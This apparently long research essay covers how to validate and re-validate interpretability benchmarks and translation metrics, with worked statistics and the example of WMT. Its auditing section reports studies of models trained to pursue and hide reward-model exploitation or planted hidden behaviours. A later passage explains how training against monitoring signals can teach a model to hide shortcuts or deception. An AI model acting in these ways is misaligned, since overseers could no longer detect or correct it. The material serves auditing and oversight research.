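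The scoring method has weaknesses that better models would not remove. A second language model reads each description and picks which of three input-output pairs came from the function. It does this ten times, and chance is 0.33. GPT-4's descriptions of functions that change strings of text scored 0.82, but when GPT-4 wrote code to reproduce the same functions, its exact-match score was only 0.23. Choosing among three pairs is easier partly because the wrong ones come from other functions. Knowing a function's true mechanism also helps little if the tests don't cover its details. When a function has an exception, only two of the ten tests cover it, so a description that omits the exception can still pass eight.

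FIND's functions are ordinary programs or a language model instructed to imitate a neuron, so success on them may not carry over to real networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small networks trained to contain known circuits, the sets of components and connections that perform a task. The researchers assign each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they run the network on two inputs and copy a component's activity from one run into the other. The network's output must then match what the program would produce if the same step were swapped. They also swap the activity of components that have no assigned step and penalize any change in output, because without this penalty those components still influenced the answers.

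On 16 of these networks, the circuit-finding method ACDC clearly beat another method, Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, did not show which was better. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, perhaps because of how they were trained. Unlike ACDC, Subnetwork Probing relies on gradients, so the result may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. The networks are also tiny, perform only one task each, and are unsuitable for testing descriptions in ordinary language.

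### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses ordinary language models, whose true mechanisms nobody knows. It tests explanations by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

The first track tests methods for finding circuits. The researchers keep the circuit's activity as it is and replace everything else with the activity from an altered input. They then compute:

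f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model favours the answer to the original input over the answer to the altered one. C is the circuit, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If f is 1, the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. The researchers plot f for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the connections. The area under the curve is larger for methods that find components that help the model answer correctly. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits depart from the model's behaviour, so 0 is best. On this second measure, random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75, while the best method for each model and task scored 0.18 or less.

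The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular quantity. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might compute that it has to carry a one. If certain features hold the carry, replacing their activity with their activity on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, and the best method learned its features from the hypothesis being tested.

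All the methods did poorly on the carry. The methods may be at fault, or the models may add numbers in some other way, and the score can't show which. A high score may also be misleading. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, found large gains from methods that transform the activity with non-linear functions. These methods are more flexible, so they might fit the hypothesis even if the model doesn't use it. Running them on a network with random weights would help rule this out.

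Exact activation patching, which tests connections one at a time, performed very differently on known and unknown mechanisms. It had the best result for GPT-2 on a much-studied grammar task, but on a network with a known circuit for the same task, it identified the true connections less well than random guessing did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Mueller and colleagues note that they could run this slow method on only a few examples, which may explain the low score.

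### Finding a planted behaviour

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested explanations in a realistic task. At Anthropic, they trained a model on invented documents about 52 faults of reward models, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the faults and to hide this. The model also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had acquired the general objective of exploiting such faults.

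Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the one that could only chat with the model did not. The fastest team used SAE features, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the training documents would have led to the same solution. An audit therefore needs a comparison group with simpler tools, as well as a success rate. This audit had only four teams, which varied in size and background, so its results can't be used to rank the tools. The training documents also described the faults openly, which may have made the task too easy.

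*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released in December 2025, gave other researchers a similar model to use as a testbed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalties. An AI agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set, and could submit up to ten guesses per audit. It succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and over 50% of the time with the best tools, which had another model write many varied prompts. Interpretability tools gave mixed results, and SAEs helped only a little.

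Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this check often failed to help the agent, which used them too rarely or followed false leads. So a valid score for a tool's output may not predict whether the tool is useful. A poor audit result, however, may be due to the agent's mistakes rather than the tool. Audit success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and it may differ again for faults that arise naturally.

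### Checks that a score should pass first

Developers can find some faults in a score at little expense, so they should look for these before paying for human evaluators or audits. If they shuffle the descriptions among the features, the score should fall to the level of a rule that ignores descriptions. If the benchmark is meant to measure what a model has learned, the score should also be lower for a model with random weights than for a trained one.

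Oikarinen and colleagues added two checks for descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. They took the list of inputs that fit a correct description and removed half of them at random, or added random inputs until the list was twice as long. A sound score should fall in both cases. They tried 18 scores and required a fall of at least 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons. Only five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. These are some of the results, with the test on neurons of known function in the last column:

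| Score | Fell when too narrow | Fell when too broad | Neurons of known function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, half the inputs chosen for high activity | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

Accuracy fails because most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 100,000 texts, and its description fits those 100 and another 100. Accuracy is 99.9%, although half the texts that fit the description do not activate the feature. F1 is 0.67 and the correlation is 0.71, so both reveal the problem.

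The second row matters most for current practice. Bills and colleagues' mixed test used strongly activating and random texts in much this way, and with that mixture even correlation often fails to detect an overly broad description. A score can also pass both checks and still be invalid. Cosine similarity passes both, for example, but depends heavily on a neuron's average activity.

### What benchmark developers usually report

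Few benchmarks of any kind come with thorough evidence of validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence, whether arguments or experiments, that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most of the review's eight recommendations also apply to interpretability benchmarks, though it did not single them out.

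Bean and colleagues recommend first defining what the benchmark measures. A "good" description of a feature might be accurate, easy to understand or useful, and a benchmark should measure these separately. They also recommend representative samples, which would rule out using only the texts that activate the feature most, and samples large enough to detect the differences of interest. They advise keeping some test items private in case models have seen the public ones in training. Finally, developers should examine the errors. If a description of a chemistry feature scores badly because the scoring model knows no chemistry, the benchmark is at fault.

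### A validation plan

Suppose a research group has built a benchmark called FeatureText, in which a language model reads a description of an SAE feature and predicts which texts activate the feature. The score is the F1 of these predictions. The group wants developers to use FeatureText to choose between methods of writing descriptions.

**Texts.** As the watermelon example showed, random texts rarely reveal that a description is too broad. The group therefore includes texts that activate the feature at every strength, random texts, and texts that don't activate it but that a search finds closest to any of its descriptions. Each type is weighted by how common it is in the whole collection.

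**Systems and features.** The group compares nine methods, including descriptions written by people, on 100 randomly drawn features that it has not used to develop the benchmark. It also tests shuffled descriptions as a tenth set, but leaves them out when it calculates agreement because one terrible system can inflate the result.

Thirty raters each read one description of every feature, so nobody learns about a feature from one description and then judges another. Three raters read each description, rate its clarity, and then predict which of 20 texts activate the feature. At 12 seconds each, the 60,000 predictions take 200 hours, about a tenth of the rating time at WMT25. If the difference in accuracy between two methods has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across features, its standard error is 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect differences of about three points.

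To validate the benchmark against known mechanisms, the group writes 100 functions with exceptions, as in FIND. Each function has a true description and three faulty ones: one that is too broad, one that is too narrow, and one that omits the exception.

In an audit, an AI agent looks for planted behaviours using descriptions from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring method. Reliably detecting a rise in success from 37% to 50% takes about 225 independent audits per group, so the auditor is an agent rather than a team of people.

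The group decides in advance which claim each result would support:

| Result | Claim |
|---|---|
| The score agrees with ratings of clarity | People find higher-scoring descriptions clearer |
| The score ranks methods as people's predictions do | Developers can use it to choose descriptions that help people predict a feature's activity |
| True descriptions beat faulty ones | The score detects these kinds of error |
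| Agents find more behaviours with high-scoring descriptions | Higher-scoring methods are more useful to such agents in such audits |

Suppose the score puts 31 of the 36 pairs of methods in the same order as people's predictions do, and four of the other five pairs differ by less than three points. But for single descriptions, it correlates at only 0.4 with people's accuracy. The raters' averages have a reliability of 0.6, so noise in them would limit the correlation to 0.77. True descriptions score highest for 93 of the 100 functions, but the agents do equally well with either set of descriptions.

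The group could then release FeatureText for choosing between description methods on similar SAEs and texts. It should warn developers not to rely on the score of a single description. It could not claim that a better score makes audits more successful. It also could not claim that the descriptions explain what a feature makes the model do, because the plan doesn't include changing a feature's activity and checking the effect.

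## How would a benchmark notice that its validity is wearing off?

Validating a metric before release covers only the methods, texts and raters of that time. Nobody can tell from the score alone if it later stops agreeing with people, so someone has to collect new human judgments and repeat the comparison. The longest-running example is WMT, which has human ratings for testing translation metrics from every year since 2008.

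### How WMT tests metrics every year

Each year the organisers choose new source texts, and companies and research groups translate them with their latest systems. Metric developers score the translations before the human ratings are ready. In 2026 their scores were due by 2 August, and the ratings were expected around September (WMT, 2026). Until then, the submission site showed only a provisional correlation with simple automatic scores, to help catch formatting mistakes, so developers couldn't tune a metric to the ratings that would decide its rank. They can train on those ratings afterwards, but the next round has new texts, systems and ratings.

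Old metrics stay in the comparison. The planned baselines for 2026 included BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1, BERTScore and COMET-22, alongside current language models. Because the old metrics don't change, a sudden shift in their results means the systems, texts, references or raters have changed.

The human standard has changed several times. WMT's archive contains rankings of translations up to 2015, direct assessments from 2016 to 2022, MQM ratings from 2020 to 2024 and ESA ratings from 2025.

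Ordinary texts may never expose a metric's blind spots, so WMT also collects "challenge sets" from outside researchers. WMT (2026) describes three rounds, in which "breakers" write examples they expect metrics to get wrong, metric developers score them with the normal test data, and the breakers analyse the results. These results don't count towards the official ranking. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists papers on whether metrics treat omissions and additions alike and whether they show gender bias across occupations.

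### What changed in 2026

WMT25 used automatic scores to help decide which systems people would rate. It also published a preliminary automatic ranking, which Kocmi and colleagues warned might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output. WMT (2026) planned to drop both practices. People would rate every main submission except obviously broken ones, and the organisers would dynamically choose what to rate to keep the work manageable. Human ratings could then expose the mistake if metrics wrongly ranked a good system last.

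Another change was that raters saw three translations of the same document on the screen at once. In Zouhar and colleagues' English–Japanese trial of this protocol, showing three translations instead of one cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average difference between two raters' scores from 20 to 17 points. The drawback is that a stronger translation lowered the scores of the others on the same screen, though the effect was very small.

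WMT26 also changed its references, from translations written from scratch to machine translations that people had corrected or an automatic procedure had selected. *In the Blind* describes the automatic procedure, which covered ten language pairs that had no human references. To choose a metric for selecting the references, its developers tested three on 25,824 translations that people had rated for WMT25. Among the best translations, MetricX correlated with the ratings at 0.495, XCOMET at 0.166 and CometKiwi at 0.071, so the developers relied almost entirely on MetricX.

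This was a sensible use of recent ratings, but it didn't guarantee good references. When people rated the selected translations, some scored up to 17 points out of 100 below the best competing systems. The procedure also lets any bias in MetricX affect every metric that uses these references.

In the WMT26 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, LLM judges came first, and some well-known trained metrics did badly. At system level, XCOMET scored 0.822 and COMETKiwi 0.724, while spBLEU, which only counts matching pieces of words, scored 0.885. COMETKiwi works without a reference, but so did the leading judges. Tencent had used XCOMET as a training reward and COMETKiwi as a data filter for its 2025 system, so the low scores are consistent with optimization having made these metrics less valid. Harder texts and new languages could also have lowered the scores. However, BLEU had also beaten several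 trained metrics at WMT25, with different texts and a different rating protocol, so one unusual test set is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Some developers have changed how they evaluate their models because of such results. At Cohere, for example, Kocmi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol instead of XCOMET or MetricX to judge their translation model.

### When to repeat the validation

An interpretability benchmark could follow a yearly schedule like WMT's. Methods change gradually, and without a fixed date it is easy to keep putting off an expensive study that might discredit one's own benchmark. But some events are good reasons not to wait for the next round:

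| Event | Why the old validation may not hold | What to repeat, and the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new class of method appears | People have never rated output of this kind | Human ratings and tests with deliberately faulty explanations, at nearly the cost of a new validation |
| Developers train or select a method on the score | The score's errors now favour that method | Human ratings of the method beside a version without that training, for a few hundred items |
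| The scoring model or its prompt changes | It is a different metric | Automatic scoring of all the outputs that people have already rated, which costs only computing time |
| The best methods nearly tie | The remaining differences may be noise | Human ratings of the best methods only, but many of them |

The first event would occur, for example, if researchers began translating a model's internal activity directly into text instead of labelling its features one by one. A benchmark validated on short labels for SAE features provides no evidence about such translations. FeatureText, the invented benchmark from the previous section, probably couldn't even score them, because knowing what a model is representing at one moment doesn't let a reader predict which other texts will activate a feature.

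### How many ratings does a re-validation need?

A small study can miss a large loss of validity. The uncertainty in a correlation r is easiest to calculate after Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[ (1 + r) / (1 − r) ]

With n independent items, the Fisher z-transform of a correlation has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). If 40 items give a correlation of 0.7 between metric scores and human judgments, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.83. If another 40 items give 0.5 a year later, the difference isn't statistically significant.

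For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall at the 5% significance level, each of two equally large rounds needs about this many items:

n = 3 + 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / (z₁ − z₂)²

| First correlation | Later correlation | Items per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 115 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 160 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 325 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 520 |

If the first round of human ratings is large, later rounds can be smaller. If the first had 500 items, the next would need only about 95 to detect a fall in the metric's correlation with human judgment from 0.7 to 0.5.

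Under the FeatureText plan, each description takes a total of 12 minutes of rating time, so 160 descriptions take 32 hours and 325 take 65 hours. FeatureText would need 325, because its score initially correlated with people's accuracy at only 0.4, and 325 descriptions would be just enough to detect a drop to 0.2. Each description should also be of a different feature, since descriptions of the same feature are not independent.

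Agreement about whole methods is harder to track. FeatureText's score initially put 31 of 36 pairs of methods in the same order as people did. A drop to 25 pairs would not be statistically significant even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't, because each method appears in eight of them.

A fall in correlation can have several causes, so the group should ask people to rate some of the old descriptions again alongside the new ones. If agreement has fallen on the old descriptions too, the raters or their instructions have probably changed. If it has fallen only on the new ones, the group can check whether the score's errors have grown or the new descriptions differ less in quality. This may double the amount of rating, but it avoids the uncertainty that remains about the cause of BLEU's decline.

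### Keeping the score out of training

Developers should report whether they used the benchmark's score, or a related one, to train a method, choose its settings, select its output or revise its descriptions. WMT already requires entrants to fill in a questionnaire about their systems. A similar question for an interpretability benchmark would take minutes to answer and would show which methods need early re-validation. This approach depends on honest answers, though, and developers may not know which signals were used to develop a language model they got from another company.

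Training on a measure can also change what it measures. Suppose developers read a model's written reasoning to count how often it takes shortcuts, then penalize the model for every shortcut it mentions. The count will probably fall, but the model may only have stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

The same could happen to a score based on a model's internal features. If developers penalize a feature that seems to represent deception, training may make the model deceive less, or make it represent deception in a way that the feature misses. The feature's activity would fall in both cases. The safest rule is to keep any signal used for monitoring out of training, though developers then give up a possibly useful training signal.

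A benchmark's developers can also withhold a second measure from everyone who submits methods. If a method's public score rises while the withheld one stays flat, people should look at its output. The withheld measure should work differently from the public one, as *In the Blind* shows. It used metrics to select references, and over the full pool of translations, MetricX, CometKiwi and XCOMET agreed closely, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. But a program that only identifies languages found that 154 of the 3,277 translations chosen by the paper's first method seemed to be in the wrong language. Of the 198 chosen for Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

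The three metrics had agreed mainly because they could all tell usable translations from broken ones. None reliably penalized fluent text in the wrong language, so a fourth metric of the same kind might not have helped. But the language program mistook correct Indonesian for Malay in nine of the 154 cases, so a disagreement between measures is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating.

For FeatureText, the withheld measure could be a test in which a language model writes new texts that fit a description and the group checks whether those texts activate the feature. This would need no human raters, but the group would have to maintain a second benchmark and replace it if developers learned how it worked.

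### Adversarial submissions

WMT's breakers look for examples that metrics score wrongly. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to translation systems in the Last Translation Benchmark, which contains 3,456 difficult inputs in 109 languages. A contributor submits an input, a correct translation and one or more rules that any correct translation must satisfy. At least eight of ten automatic translations have to break a rule, the human translation has to pass, and another contributor reviews the submission.

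In one input, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. The rule for that input forbids the usual Czech word for a female nurse, which several leading systems used. A language model checks translations against the rules. The model might have made the same mistake if asked to translate the sentence, or missed it if asked for a general score, but the rule specifies what to look for.

People could attack an interpretability benchmark by submitting false descriptions that get high scores. One description in Liu's study would have been a good entry, because it mentioned only Italian words for "in the" although the feature responded to several languages. The contributor would attach a counterexample such as "InThe", and anyone could run the model to confirm that it activates the feature. This is easier to check than a translation rule, because nobody has to judge whether the feature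 is active.

Other contributors could submit changes to the model itself, like the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues used to raise explanation scores. Reviewing submissions takes time. Successful attacks are also not typical of ordinary use, so the benchmark should report them separately from its main score, as WMT does.

### Version numbers and retirement

FeatureText's score depends on the texts, the prompt and the language model that makes the predictions. If any of these changes, the benchmark needs a new version number, and developers should not compare scores across versions unless someone has rerun the old methods. The Last Translation Benchmark is also released in versions. The first contains the submissions accepted before 1 September 2026, and later versions will add more. Rerunning the old methods takes computing time, and it may be impossible if their developers never published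 the descriptions.

The group should also decide in advance when it will stop ranking methods by the score. It could stop if the correlation with people's accuracy is significantly below its original level in two successive rounds, or if a rule that ignores the descriptions does as well as the best method. Requiring two rounds protects against an unlucky sample but leaves a bad score in use for another year. If the group waits for a failure before setting these criteria, many published results will already depend on the score, and their authors will have reasons to defend it.

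A retired metric should stay in the comparison as a baseline. The WMT organisers told researchers in 2022 to stop using BLEU, yet three years later it ranked above COMET-22 and MetricX-25. If WMT had removed BLEU, the comparison would not have shown that these two trained metrics had fallen behind it.

### Correcting automatic scores with a few human ratings

Besides showing whether a score is good enough to use alone, human ratings can be used to correct it. Suppose FeatureText has scored two methods on 1,000 features, and people have judged both on a random 100 of these. The automatic score puts method A ahead by 6 points on the other 900 features and by 5 points on the 100, where people put A ahead by only 2. The score exaggerated A's lead by 3 points on the features people judged, so the corrected lead is 6 − 3 = 3 points.

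Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call this prediction-powered evaluation. Their general formula is:

corrected difference = λ · m₁ + (h − λ · m₂)

Here m₁ is the metric's average difference between two systems on the items without human ratings, m₂ is its average difference on the items with them, and h is the difference in human ratings. If λ is 0, the metric drops out of the formula. The best λ depends on how closely the metric's differences follow the human ones. In the example, λ was 1.

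If there are many more automatic scores than human ratings, the share of ratings saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the human and automatic differences on single items. A correlation of 0.7 saves about 49% of the ratings, and 0.5 saves 25%. With this method, an evaluation needs more human ratings as the metric loses validity, but the result stays unbiased as long as the ratings come from a random sample of the current outputs. A correction calculated on last year's methods may therefore be wrong for this year's.

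Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of WMT data by hiding most of the human ratings. The 95% confidence intervals based on GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human ratings alone. With very few ratings, the standard significance test could produce too many false positives, and a permutation test was more reliable. The method also ignores disagreement between raters.

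Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang had used the same principle in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) and found that the automatic metrics of the time cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13% for summarization and question answering. They also proved that no other unbiased method could do better with the same metric and the same kind of ratings, so larger savings required better metrics or less noisy human judgments.

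A benchmark can also use the ratings to rank its metrics. *Bidimensional Leaderboards* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) proposed leaderboards that accept both text generators and metrics. Each leaderboard ranks metrics by their correlation with human ratings, and each new generator adds text for the metrics to score. The leaderboard then ranks the generators by a score that combines a few of the metrics. In the paper's analysis, most metrics overrated machine-written text compared with human-written text, which an ordinary leaderboard would not have revealed.

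An interpretability leaderboard of this kind would accept methods of describing features as well as ways of scoring the descriptions. Nobody would have to choose one permanent score at the start, although someone would still have to pay for human ratings of new methods.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Re-validating FeatureText with 325 new and 325 old descriptions would take about 130 hours of rating. This is a lot for a small research group, but far less than one round of WMT takes, and much less than the work other researchers would waste by optimizing a score that no longer tracks human judgment. A benchmark that nobody uses to make decisions may not need re-validation.

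Finding expert raters can be harder than finding the money to pay them. In 2026 the organisers of WMT's metrics task dropped English–Korean because they could not get human ratings for it, and English–Japanese because they were not sure they could get them. They could have kept both pairs and assumed that the earlier results still applied. An interpretability benchmark that has no raters for features about chemistry or a rare language should likewise leave those features out of its claims.

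New tests make it harder to compare one year with another. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues point out that human scores from different campaigns are not on the same scale, so comparing a new model fairly with old ones requires rating the old ones again. Metrics are also hard to compare across years, as chrF's unexplained rise between 2025 and 2026 showed. Rating some old items again and changing only one part of the procedure at a time both help. WMT rarely manages to change only one part, partly because it is also trying to improve the test.

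Withheld tests are the hardest to defend, because outsiders can't check them. Chen could discover that the most active token was nearly always in the middle of Neuronpedia's examples only because the examples and the software were public. A secret test could have the same flaw for years without outsiders noticing. The best compromise is probably to keep each set of items secret for one round and then publish it with the human ratings. An outside group with access could examine the set in the meantime, but if the company running the benchmark also submits methods, its competitors would still have to trust it a good deal.
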